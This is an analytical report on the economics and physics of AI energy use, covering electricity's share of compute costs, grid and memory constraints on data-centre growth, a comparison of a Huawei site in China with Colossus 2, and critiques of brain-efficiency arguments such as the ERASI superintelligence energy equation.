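| *Beyond Benchmarks* | about 10% | One GPU and its maintenance |
| Epoch AI | 7% | Whole data centre |
| Phillips-Robins and colleagues | under 5% | Data centre's revenue |

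The estimates aren't fully independent, because Phillips-Robins and colleagues took their hardware costs from Epoch AI. But they would all have to be badly wrong for electricity to be the main cost.

### Why power equipment is a separate cost

A data centre needs substations, transformers and backup generators before it can run any chips. Accountants treat this equipment as a capital cost because the owner pays for it once and uses it for many years. The owner has to buy enough equipment for the site's peak power, while the cost of electricity depends mainly on the energy used. If the chips stand idle for a month, the electricity bill falls but the cost of the equipment stays the same.

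In the example above, electricity costs $1,020 a year per chip, and electrical systems add $490. Together, these costs of supplying power make up 11% of the total. Presenting that combined share as electricity alone would overstate what electricity costs.

Electricity costs and capital costs partly overlap. Newkirk and colleagues explain that utilities charge large customers a capacity fee as well as a price per kilowatt-hour. Part of the electricity bill therefore pays for power lines and substations outside the data centre. A company that generates its own electricity pays for the power station directly, which moves much of its energy cost from the bill to capital spending.

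To compare these arrangements, Newkirk and colleagues spread the cost of generating equipment over all the energy it delivers. For a site in West Texas with 100,000 GPUs and no grid connection, they estimate that solar panels and batteries would supply power at 27 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, the electricity for one Blackwell chip would cost $3,300 a year, or 20% of the chip's total annual cost. That total would be only 16% higher than with grid power, and a company might accept the increase to avoid waiting years for a grid connection.

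### The price of running a machine at the brain's rate

Carlsmith's best guess for the brain is 10^15 FLOP/s. At an H100's peak efficiency, that much computing takes about 700 watts, which costs about 6 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. At the same price, the brain's 20 watts would cost about a sixth of a cent an hour, so its 35-fold advantage in efficiency would save less than 6 cents an hour.

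Even a machine that used 10,000 times the brain's power, or 200 kilowatts, would use only $16 of electricity an hour. Cottier and colleagues estimate that AI research staff cost their employers a median of $330,000 a year, including equity and benefits. For someone who works 2,000 hours a year, that is $165 an hour, about ten times the cost of the machine's electricity.

Including the cost of hardware changes the comparison. Newkirk and colleagues report that a server with eight H100s draws 7.3 kilowatts on average. With 14% added for the building, each chip accounts for about 1.04 kilowatts, so a 200-kilowatt machine has about 190 chips. Renting them at $2.40 an hour each would cost roughly $460 an hour, nearly three times as much as the researcher.

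Renting about 70 chips costs as much as the researcher, $165 an hour, and together those chips use 3,600 times the brain's power. For a worker who costs $30 an hour, the costs are equal at 12 or 13 chips, which use about 650 times the brain's power. A machine can therefore be far less energy-efficient than a brain and still be cheaper than a person, but the efficiency gap can't be as large as it could be if electricity were the only cost.

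The amount of computation needed to match a brain matters more than the price of electricity. The table below covers Carlsmith's range for the brain, with H100s running at a more realistic 40% of their peak speed:

| Computation needed | H100s | Electricity per hour | Rent per hour, including electricity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 0.025 | $0.002 | $0.06 |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 2.5 | $0.21 | $6 |
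| 10^17 FLOP/s | 250 | $21 | $600 |

At the best-guess estimate, a brain-scale machine would cost much less per hour than the worker paid $30 an hour. At the high end, it would cost more than the researcher, although its electricity would still cost less than either person's pay. These prices cover only computing power, and software that can do either person's job with that much computing power may not exist.

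### When a more efficient chip is worth buying

A chip that did the same work as a Blackwell chip on half the power would save about $510 of electricity a year, or roughly $2,000 over a four-year life. A company building a new site could also buy half as much electrical and cooling equipment, which would save $6,300 per chip. That equipment lasts 15 years, so the saving over the chip's four years is about $1,700.

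The total saving of $3,700 is 9% of the rack's price per chip. If the more efficient chip cost 20% more, a company with plenty of power would save money by buying the less efficient one. In a building that already had its power and cooling equipment, even a 5% higher price would cancel the saving.

Efficiency becomes much more valuable when a site can't get more power, because the power it saves can run more chips. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a 100-megawatt data centre full of Blackwell chips can bring in nearly $200 million a month. At 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs at most about $5.5 million a month, so halving its power use would save less than $3 million.

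But the company could use the freed capacity to run a second set of chips and earn up to another $200 million. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts servers and network equipment at $26 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. At that price, the extra hardware would cost about $54 million a month over four years. The extra revenue would far exceed that cost if the company could find customers for twice as much computing.

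Without such a shortage, buyers have more reason to compare chips by computation per dollar than by computation per joule. In its results for early 2026, quoted in Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026*, Amazon promotes its Trainium2 chip as having about 30% better "price performance" than comparable GPUs. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* concludes that US data centres can be much more cost-efficient than Chinese ones, despite China's reputation for cheap electricity, because access to better chips matters more.

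Low electricity costs also give owners a reason to keep old chips running. An H100 uses about 9 cents of electricity an hour, so an owner who has already paid for it can make money at a rent far below $2.40 an hour. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* points out that companies can move older chips to less demanding work. Electricity savings alone would rarely justify replacing a chip early, but a company short of power might replace one to free up grid capacity for a faster chip.

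## Does the supply of power limit AI progress?

Electricity makes up only about 7% of the cost of AI computing, so its price does little to hold developers back. But a company that can easily afford power may still wait years for a grid connection, and it can't run its chips without power. The dispute over power is therefore mostly about whether suppliers can connect enough of it as fast as developers want to grow.

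### How much power AI uses

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI data centres could draw at most about 30 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2025, roughly what New York State uses at its peak. AI-focused data centres used 155 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, an average of 18 GW. The average was below the maximum because many sites opened during the year and few run at full load all the time.

The IEA says that AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, while data centres of all kinds used 17% more. In its central projection, total data-centre use roughly doubles from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. Use by AI-focused centres triples to 465 TWh over the same period, growing about 25% a year, half the rate of 2025.

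In a 2025 paper with EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, Epoch AI found it plausible that AI would have more than 100 GW of capacity worldwide by 2030. The IEA's forecast of 465 TWh is lower, equal to an average of 53 GW, or about 75 GW of capacity if sites run at 71% of full load. Even 100 GW would mean that growth in capacity had slowed sharply. If capacity doubled every year from 30 GW, it would reach 960 GW by the end of 2030, equal to about a quarter of the world's average electricity generation in 2025.

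Mytton lists forecasts of electricity use by all US data centres in 2030 that range from 383 to 793 TWh. He is sceptical of the high end because the incentive to save money on energy has eventually led to better efficiency in the past.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first with 1,037 megawatts (MW) for computing equipment in November 2026, followed by SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee with 946 MW. The record power capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, a 2.3-fold increase each year. Over about the same period, according to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity doubled every seven months, a 3.3-fold increase each year. The computing these sites get from each watt has therefore grown 1.4-fold each year (3.3 divided by 2.3), about as fast as the efficiency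 of leading chips.

The record may now grow more slowly. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. If the record kept doubling every ten months, it would reach about 3,600 MW by then. A new project could still beat Fairwater, but gigawatt sites take about two years to build, so it would have to start soon.

### The growth arithmetic

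The computing used in a training run is the power multiplied by the length of the run and by the operations the chips perform per joule. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computing used to train leading language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020. Power has roughly doubled each year and chip efficiency has grown 1.4 times, which leaves

5 ÷ (2 × 1.4) ≈ 1.8

so other changes must have contributed a factor of about 1.8 a year.

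Epoch AI's paper with EPRI found that training runs have lengthened by 26% to 50% a year, which accounts for much of the unexplained factor and reduces it to between 1.2 and 1.4. Shorter number formats could explain most of the rest. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic gives two to four times as many operations per joule, a gain of 15% to 32% a year if developers made that switch over five years. Keeping the chips busier may also have helped. The growth rates are also uncertain. The EPRI paper uses 4 to 5 times for computing and 2.2 times for power, which leaves a factor of only 1.3 to 1.6 to explain.

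These extra sources of growth will run out. Many training runs already last more than 100 days, and if run length grew by 40% a year, a run that takes 100 days today would take about a year and a half in five years. By the end of such a run, the developer's methods would be out of date. Epoch AI expects run length to grow by only 10% to 20% a year. A chip that is busy 40% of the time can increase its output at most 2.5-fold, and developers can't keep halving the length of numbers that are already 4 or 8 bits long.

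Developers will then need either faster growth in power or slower growth in computing. Epoch AI and EPRI forecast that the power for the largest training run will grow by a factor of 2.2 to 2.9 a year and reach 4 to 16 GW by 2030. They didn't model in detail whether anyone could supply that much. The largest power plant in the United States has a capacity of about 7 GW.

### The case that power is the limit

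*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, published in March 2025 by the Washington think tank CSIS, assumes that electricity is the tightest constraint on US computing capacity. Epoch AI once leaned toward the same view. It found that developers could probably get the chips and capital they needed but might run short of power by the end of the decade, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Ostrovsky notes that AI companies also warn that the United States could lose its lead over China because of energy constraints.

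Their main evidence is that power equipment takes longer to get than a data centre takes to build. Most of the waiting times below come from the IEA report *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), which is also the source of the projections above. The building time comes from Epoch AI.

| What a developer needs | Typical wait |
| --- | --- |
| Gigawatt data centre | about 2 years |
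| Transformers | 2 to 3 years |
| Gas turbines | about 5 years |
| Grid connection | up to 5 to 10 years in many places |

Grid connections are slow partly because the operator has to study how each new customer would affect the network. In Texas, requests from large customers, mostly data centres, grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to more than 230 GW in January 2026. The state's record demand is 85 GW. The Texas queue is several times the capacity of all the world's AI data centres, so developers can't intend to build all of it. But requests for projects that are never built still take up the operator's time and delay the others. Many grid operators now ask for larger deposits or prioritise projects that are ready.

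Local opposition adds to the delays. According to a count cited by Spencer and Singh, opponents blocked or delayed 20 US projects, worth a total of $98 billion, in the second quarter of 2025. *Powering AI data centers with free market reforms*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues against a federal moratorium on building data centres, an idea it attributes to Senator Bernie Sanders and some state lawmakers.

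The events of 2026 support part of this case. The IEA expected shortages to hold back construction, so it kept its projection for 2030 almost unchanged from the year before, even though five large technology companies planned to raise their capital spending by 75%. But the shortages it listed include chips and memory as well as power, and large sites kept opening. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, grew from about 300 MW in operation in April to 824 MW in November. Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that US projects still move faster than those in most other countries, though grid capacity, permits and politics are becoming harder to deal with.

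### Ways around the grid

In December 2025, four Epoch AI researchers argued that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Ostrovsky, writing for the same organisation in July 2026, thinks the United States will "probably" generate enough power, mainly because companies willing to pay for the chips will probably pay for power too, even at prices well above the grid's. Computing would cost only 16% more at the price Newkirk and colleagues estimated for off-grid solar power.

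On-site gas turbines are the quickest alternative so far. Ostrovsky gives the example of xAI, which brought a 140 MW data centre into operation in 122 days. But the turbines at the company's first Memphis site reportedly lacked pollution controls, and nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply nearby.

It is less clear whether on-site gas generation works at scale. An AI data centre's power draw can swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second, and turbines need maintenance, so the IEA calculates that a site supplying itself needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, and a developer may wait as long for a turbine as for a grid connection. When the IEA checked satellite images, only about a fifth of the US projects with on-site gas had started clearing land or building. The IEA expects on-site gas to power 15 to 27 GW of data centres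 by 2030. On the forecasts above, AI capacity would grow by 45 to 70 GW over the same period, so on-site gas could cover a useful share of the growth but probably not most of it.

Developers can add solar power quickly, and it doesn't depend on turbines. According to Works in Progress, the highest solar output on the Texas grid rose from 4 GW in December 2020 to 29.8 GW in September 2025. Batteries can store some of this energy for the evening, but most run down after a few hours, so a data centre that trains models around the clock still needs another source of power.

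Flexible demand might free up more power than either. A grid has to be large enough for the few hours of highest demand, so much of it stands idle the rest of the time. A Duke University study reported by Mother Jones (2025) found that the existing US system could serve nearly 100 GW more if large new customers cut their use by 0.5% over a year, at the right times. Ostrovsky gives 76 GW for a cut of 0.25%, which for a data centre is equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours a year. At the revenue that Phillips-Robins and colleagues assumed, a 100 MW site would lose about $6 million in those hours, compared with up to $2.4 billion if it opened a year later.

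Ostrovsky says that, with such a large gap, more companies would already have done this if it were easy, and that proposals for overcoming the technical problems are at an early stage. The national total also doesn't show local limits, since spare capacity in one region doesn't help a site at the end of an overloaded line in another. As of 2026, flexible demand is promising but has little track record.

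Developers can also divide a training run among several sites, so that no single grid has to supply all the power. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes the simplest method. At each training step, every site processes part of a large batch of data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The sites then combine their results before starting the next step. Epoch AI sketched a 10 GW run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres. Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses. Epoch AI expects most developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first, which suggests that they don't yet consider decentralized training worth the extra complexity.

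Splitting a training run across sites lets a company use many moderate power connections instead of waiting for one very large one, though it doesn't reduce the total power the run needs. Answering users' requests, known as inference, is even easier to spread out, because each request can go to any site with spare capacity. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training, experiments and inference each used about a third of AI's power.

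### Chips, memory and money

Even with unlimited power, developers couldn't grow as fast as they would like, because memory is in short supply. Chip designers need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Spencer and Singh report that memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. A new factory takes two years to start production, so they expect the shortage to last until at least late 2027.

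They cite an estimate that memory production can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year until then. With cooling and other overhead, those servers would need 30 to 35 GW, just enough to double the world's AI capacity in 2026. Doubling it again in 2027 would take 60 GW, which memory makers couldn't support even if every grid had enough power.

The memory shortage also suggests that in early 2026 many buyers found power easier to get than chips. Companies would have little reason to pay ten times as much for memory if they expected the finished chips to sit unused for lack of electricity. However, some may be stocking up early, and phone and computer makers compete for the same factories, which could also raise prices. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand for AI chips as greater than supply.

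Chip production also limits training. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, half as fast as the computing used in the largest training runs. Longer runs make up some of the difference. To make up the rest, the leading developers have to use a growing share of the world's chips for a single model, which they can't do indefinitely.

Money may be the tightest limit in the long run. Epoch AI and EPRI forecast a training run that would need 4 to 16 GW. A leading AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, including chips, so a site for that run would cost $160 billion to $800 billion. The largest operators have announced $715 billion of capital spending for 2026, which will use nearly all the cash their businesses generate. Further growth in spending therefore depends on lenders and shareholders, and share prices across much of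 the industry stopped rising between October 2025 and February 2026. If investors doubt the returns, construction could slow before a shortage of turbines becomes the limit.

These limits also affect one another. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium, which chip factories use for cooling, until the 2026 conflict in the Middle East damaged its gas facilities. The conflict also raised energy costs and threatened investment from the Gulf. Josh You of Epoch AI judged in April that a long crisis could slow the expansion of data centres but probably wouldn't stop it.

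After 2027, the supply of power may again limit AI progress more than the supply of memory. Memory makers should have new factories by then, but a developer who applied for a grid connection in 2025 could still be waiting in 2030 or later.

### A site with plenty of energy and too few chips

China is a useful comparison because it has abundant electricity but can't freely buy the best chips. US export controls keep most of Nvidia's leading products from Chinese companies, so many rely on Huawei. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines one of the country's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia.

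They first used satellite images to estimate each building's power from the type, size and number of its cooling units, which have to remove all the heat the computers produce. Blurred fan blades and what looked like water vapour showed which buildings were running. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside, and arrived at about 113,000 chips with the computing power of 81,000 H100s. The uncertainty is large, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

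The table combines their results with power figures from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) and its list of the largest sites:

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power for computing equipment | 170 MW | 946 MW | 5.6 |
| Computing power, in H100s | 81,000 | about 1.1 million | 14 |
| H100s per megawatt | 480 | 1,200 | 2.5 |

Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, because Colossus 2 uses 5.6 times as much power and its chips are 2.5 times as efficient. By another Epoch AI estimate, Colossus 2 has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, which would lower the 7% to 5%.

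Chip supply explains the difference in size better than power does, even though the 5.6 makes power look like the main problem at first. Horinger's four finished AI buildings have cooling for 286 MW, but Epoch AI expects them to use only 216 MW once all four are running, because about a quarter of the racks in the area are empty. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips, each equal to roughly three-quarters of an H100. All of them in a single data centre would have had about 60% of the computing power of Colossus 2. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped Google-designed TPUs equal to 2 million H100s.

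Huawei's main constraint in 2026 is its supply of high-bandwidth memory, according to Epoch AI, which estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory. By 2028, Nvidia should have only 11 times as much, because Chinese memory production is growing. But Nvidia's chips should by then do nine times as much computing per gigabyte as Huawei's, up from nearly three times in 2026.

Cheap energy lets Huawei make up for some of this. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips, more than five times as many as Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack. SemiAnalysis calculated that each Huawei chip has a third of the performance of an Nvidia chip, but the whole system is almost twice as fast. It also draws 559 kilowatts against 145, so Nvidia's rack does 2.3 times as much computing per watt, according to Tom's Hardware. In *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, Tom's Hardware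 points out that this hardly matters to buyers who can't get Nvidia's rack, especially since electricity in some parts of China fell from about $91 to $56 per megawatt-hour between 2022 and 2025.

But this approach uses up scarce chips to take advantage of plentiful power. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a larger planned site with Huawei's newer 950DT chips. Those 160,000 chips would equal about 78,000 H100s, roughly the same computing capacity as Horinger, judging by Epoch AI's estimate for the same chip in Horinger's next building.

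China also has more than 24 GW of data-centre capacity for all purposes, compared with 56 GW in the United States by the end of 2026, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). The United States therefore has a little over twice China's capacity, a far smaller lead than Nvidia's over Huawei in chips.

The comparison shows that abundant power can't make up for a severe shortage of chips. It is weaker evidence about the United States, where companies can buy the best chips and may run short of power first.

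### Can better efficiency raise total consumption?

When a technology becomes more efficient, people may use so much more of it that total energy use rises, which is called the Jevons paradox. Whether this happens depends on how much the cost of a task falls and how strongly customers respond. Economists measure the response by elasticity. With an elasticity of 1.5, a 1% cut in price raises use by about 1.5%.

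Two kinds of improvement have very different effects. Software that needs half the computing for a task halves nearly the whole cost, because the task occupies the chips for half as long. A chip that does the same work on half the power, at the same price and speed, reduces the total cost by only 3.5%, since electricity is 7% of it. The table shows what follows from each if the elasticity stays constant:

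| Improvement | Elasticity | Tasks done | Electricity used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software needing half the computing | 0.5 | 1.4× | 0.7× |
| Software needing half the computing | 1.5 | 2.8× | 1.4× |
| Chip using half the power | 1.5 | 1.05× | 0.53× |
| Chip using half the power, at a site short of power | not relevant | 2× | 1× |

So a chip that only saves electricity is unlikely to cause a rebound through its price. To cancel out the saving, customers would have to double their use in response to a 3.5% price cut. At a site short of power, the saving disappears because the operator uses the freed power to run more chips. New chips usually do more work per dollar as well as per joule, which can increase demand much as better software does.

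Recent history is consistent with a strong rebound but doesn't prove one. The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, because models gained abilities that were previously unavailable at any price. Ostrovsky says that developers have also used the savings for larger models. Spencer and Singh point out that an AI agent can work without a person waiting for it, so human attention no longer limits how much AI people use.

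Rebound isn't inevitable. In the 2010s people used far more digital services, but data centres' electricity use grew much more slowly, mainly because companies moved work from inefficient server rooms to large cloud facilities. Mytton warns that AI developers can't repeat this efficiency gain, since they already run their models in such facilities.

### When efficiency speeds up progress

If no developer could get more power, a 40% yearly gain in chip efficiency would still allow computing to grow 40% a year. But the computing used for training has been growing fivefold a year, and more efficient chips couldn't sustain that pace without more power.

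Where the supply of chips is the limit, saving electricity adds almost no computing capacity. If Huawei's chips used half the power, its customers would have lower bills but no more chips. They would gain much more from a design that did more computing with each gigabyte of memory. For a developer short of money, saving electricity would cut costs by only a few per cent.

Better software helps in all these cases, because a task that needs less computing also needs less power, memory and money. Spencer and Singh cite research finding that the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance has halved about every eight months. That is a gain of 2.8 times a year, compared with 1.4 times from more efficient chips.

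## Does the brain's efficiency show how far AI can go?

Some writers conclude from the brain's efficiency that superhuman AI would need more energy than society has. Others conclude that computers will soon stop improving because the brain is already near the physical limit, and still others that AI could one day run on 20 watts. They start from roughly the same facts about the brain but disagree because they make different assumptions about how energy relates to ability.

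### The ERASI equation

In *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan argue that a superintelligence is very unlikely to emerge on present-day chips, because it would need far more power than any country can generate. They estimate the power with what they call the ERASI equation, for "energy requirement of artificial superintelligence":

power = E × f × G × s

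| Term | Meaning | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E | Power of one brain | 12 W |
| f | Power a computer needs for the same computation, as a multiple of the brain's | 2.7 × 10^13 |
| G | Number of people whose combined intelligence the AI has to match | 8 × 10^9 |
| s | How far the AI has to surpass them | 3 |

The product is 7.8 × 10^24 watts, more than six trillion times the generating capacity of the United States. If the AI had to surpass only one person, G would be 1 and the product would be 9.7 × 10^14 watts, still about 800 times US capacity. The value of s is based on chimpanzees, whose brains are about a third the size of human brains.

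The value of f comes from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail:

1. Simulating 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts.
2. A mouse brain has ten times as many neurons, which would take 2.7 megawatts. A human brain has about a thousand times as many as a mouse, which would take 2.7 gigawatts.
3. The computer needed more than eight hours to simulate one second of brain activity, so it ran about 30,000 times slower than life. Keeping up with a real brain would take 30,000 times as much power, or about 8 × 10^13 watts.

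The 2.7 gigawatts is less than three times what the largest AI site draws, but it would only run a simulated brain far slower than real time.

The calculation also appears to contain an error. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives about 2.3 × 10^8, but Stiefel and Coggan use 9 × 10^8, which makes their results four times too high.

That error has a small effect compared with their other choices. In a preprint of the paper, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, they set G at 8 million instead of 8 billion, reasoning that about 1% of people plan and coordinate society's work and spend a tenth of their lives doing it. The preprint's most optimistic case, which assumes a single brain and a thousandfold saving from leaving out biological detail, comes to 10^13 watts, nearly a trillion times less than the published estimate.

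### Copying neurons or matching abilities

The value of f measures how much power it takes to imitate neurons in great biological detail. A machine that only has to match a person's abilities may not need to imitate neurons at all.

Stiefel and Coggan anticipate this objection. They agree that an AI needn't copy the brain's structure, but they insist it must carry out the same amount of computation, and they rule out "shortcuts" through clever programming. In their analogy, a car and an ox work very differently, but pulling a cart a given distance takes the same energy with either.

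The analogy doesn't hold for computing, because the number of operations a task needs depends on the method. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, gives the example of sorting a list of a thousand items, which takes a person about an hour and a computer microseconds. The person's brain uses 72,000 joules in that hour, while a 150-watt laptop processor would use 0.15 joules even if it took a millisecond.

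Sandberg was answering the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who claimed in 2015 that a computer with the brain's capacity would need more than 10 terawatts and that hardware would take about 120 years to close the gap. Sandberg remarked that assuming a number of operations and then calculating the energy "will give you any answer you want". Krauss's figure implied about 4 × 10^20 operations a second, more than most published estimates for the brain.

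The power needed to copy a brain depends on the level of detail. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) quote a range of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s. They use "emulation" only for a model that reproduces the brain's internal workings at a chosen level of detail, and nobody knows which level is enough. They estimate that a cluster like xAI's Colossus, with 100,000 H100s, could run a model of a human brain with fairly simple neurons. At 1,500 watts per H100, including its share of the building's power, the cluster would draw 150 megawatts, about 500,000 times less than the real-time Blue Brain figure. This assumes that the chips never wait for data, and the model leaves out long-term learning.

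Waiting for data is a serious problem in practice. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of 86 billion simple neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer. The program sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1% of the peak speed of the processors it used, probably because each impulse makes them fetch scattered data from memory. The simulation produced resting activity like that of healthy and epileptic brains. But its synapses never change, so it can't learn, and the paper doesn't present it as able to think. Having as many neurons as a person evidently isn't enough to give a machine a person's abilities.

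### Other values for the same equation

Carlsmith's best guess of 10^15 FLOP/s gives a very different f. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses the same figure as its benchmark for a human mind. The Blue Brain simulation, scaled up to a human brain at normal speed, would need about 4 × 10^23 FLOP/s, or 440 million times Carlsmith's figure. The computer that ran the simulation also performed only about 1/260 as many operations per joule as an H100 at its peak, though probably on higher-precision numbers.

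If a data centre delivers 10^12 FLOP per joule, 10^15 FLOP/s takes 1 kilowatt. The table keeps s at 3 and changes the other terms:

| Power to match one brain | One person | 8 million people | 8 billion people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.2 × 10^14 W (ERASI) | 9.7 × 10^14 W | 7.8 × 10^21 W | 7.8 × 10^24 W |
| 100 kW (10^17 FLOP/s) | 300 kW | 2.4 TW | 2,400 TW |
| 1 kW (10^15 FLOP/s) | 3 kW | 24 GW | 24 TW |

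With the preprint's 8 million people and Carlsmith's best guess, the equation gives 24 gigawatts, less than the world's AI data centres could already draw at the end of 2025. With 8 billion people, it gives 24 terawatts, more than the world's total energy use. But 8 billion is hard to justify, because most human thinking is about people's own lives, and an AI wouldn't have to repeat that thinking to outdo humanity in science or strategy.

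These lower figures don't show that a superintelligence would run on 24 gigawatts. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses "brain-equivalent" as a unit of computing and doesn't claim that this many FLOP/s would be enough to reproduce a mind, which would also take suitable software and enough memory.

### The AI systems of 2026

The performance of actual AI systems is a more direct test. A 12-watt brain uses 2.4 watt-hours in the 12 minutes allowed for an AIME mathematics problem. If a computer needed 2.7 × 10^13 times as much, one problem would take 65 terawatt-hours, about 40% of what all AI-focused data centres used in 2025. In Yang and Armour's 2026 tests, the most efficient of the strong models used 1.5 watt-hours of GPU energy per correct answer.

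Stiefel and Coggan would not accept this as proof of human-level intelligence, because they exclude success in limited domains and want a machine to match the highest human abilities, including agency and adaptation. That is a reasonable standard for intelligence, but it doesn't justify the energy estimate, which assumes that equal results need equal computation. In contest mathematics, a demanding mental task, that assumption is wrong by a factor of more than ten trillion.

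The same goes for everything else AI did in 2026. Even if AI data centres doubled their capacity that year to 60 gigawatts, they had less than a ten-thousandth of the power the equation requires to surpass one person. AI might still lack some ability that depends on the fine biological detail of neurons, and imitating that detail could take enormous power, but nobody has identified such an ability.

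Chiel and colleagues, including Coggan, nevertheless repeated the argument in February 2026. They applied it to "Agent 4", a superintelligent system in the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, and called the progress it represents "very likely physically impossible" with current chip designs because of its energy consumption. They base this partly on the ERASI equation, so the claim depends on the assumption that an AI has to do as much computation as a detailed simulation of neurons.

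### How many years of hardware progress remain?

In 2023 Ho and colleagues put the efficiency gain still available beyond the H100 at 50-fold to 1,000-fold, and most likely around 200-fold. At a growth rate of 40% a year, the time needed is the logarithm of the gain divided by the logarithm of 1.4. The last column uses the slower pace of 16-bit arithmetic between the H100 and Rubin, a factor of 1.6 in four years:

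| Remaining gain | Years at 40% a year | Limit reached, counting from 2023 | Years at the slower pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50× | 12 | 2035 | 33 |
| 200× | 16 | 2039 | 45 |
| 1,000× | 21 | 2044 | 59 |

The slower pace postpones the limit but also means that developers gain less each year.

Reaching the limit would not stop developers from building larger systems. Ho and colleagues calculate that chips at their central estimate of the limit, supplied with all the energy the world used in 2021, could perform about 10^35 FLOP in a year. That is about 10 billion times the computation used to train GPT-4. Nobody could devote that much energy to AI. A thousandth of it would still allow a training run 10 million times as large as GPT-4's, though developers would probably run out of money before they ran out of energy.

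### Cannell's case for slower progress

Jacob Cannell argues that the brain is close to the practical efficiency limit for ordinary computers, and he uses this claim to predict how fast AI will improve after it matches people. If the brain were a million times less efficient than the limit, hardware could improve a millionfold beyond the brain's level, and AI systems that designed chips might achieve this very quickly. Forecasters call such a sudden jump a hard takeoff. If the brain is near the limit, hardware that matches its efficiency has little room left to improve, so Cannell expects a slower takeoff.

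He doesn't think energy makes human-level AI impractical. He estimated that, with the right software, about 1,000 GPUs could run 1,000 brain-sized agents, each using a kilowatt or less. He argues that adding GPUs would mainly provide more agents rather than faster ones, because the time needed to move a brain-sized set of parameters through memory limits how fast each agent can think.

His critics dispute the physics, and they also doubt that his conclusion would follow even if he were right about the physics. The limit applies to operations per joule, and a better program can do more with each operation. People's brains run on similar amounts of power, yet some people can solve problems that others can't. Chips can also use methods that need thousands of steps in quick succession, which neurons are too slow to carry out, and some of those methods may need far less computation.

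Sandberg gives the example of Izhikevich's neuron model, which takes about a hundredth of the computation of the Hodgkin-Huxley equations and may still reproduce the behaviour that matters. He thinks special-purpose hardware could save another one or two orders of magnitude.

Recent software progress also supports the critics' case. It cuts the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of about 2.8 a year. At that rate, software would deliver a 200-fold gain in about five years, as much as Ho and colleagues expect from all future improvement in ordinary chips. The rate may not last, but nobody has found a limit for software comparable to the one for chips.

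Ho and colleagues mention adiabatic computing, the gradual charging used in reversible chips, as a possible way past their limit. This hardware is still far from commercial use, so it is a weaker reason than software to expect fast progress.

Cannell's argument is therefore reasonable as a forecast about one source of progress. If he is right about the brain, a hard takeoff couldn't come from ordinary chips becoming a million times more efficient than brains, though better software or companies running many more chips could still cause one.

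### The brain as an existence proof

The brain shows that a physical system can think at a human level on 20 watts, or 100 watts including the body that keeps it alive, so the laws of physics do not require more power than that. The brain also learns what an adult knows on a few megawatt-hours, though it starts with a structure that evolution provided.

Stiefel and Coggan accept this but doubt that microchips can do the same. They think engineers may need large organic molecules arranged on many scales, as in living cells. An existence proof can't settle whether they are right, because the only proven example is made of cells. It also doesn't show how to write the software or how long the work will take.

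For digital chips, the answer depends on how much computation human-level thought needs. The table combines three possible amounts with the H100's peak efficiency and the central estimates by Ho and colleagues of the limit for ordinary chips. It leaves out memory and cooling:

| Computation needed | H100 | Limit, 16-bit | Limit, 4-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 700 W | 3.4 W | 0.2 W |
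| 10^17 FLOP/s | 71 kW | 340 W | 21 W |
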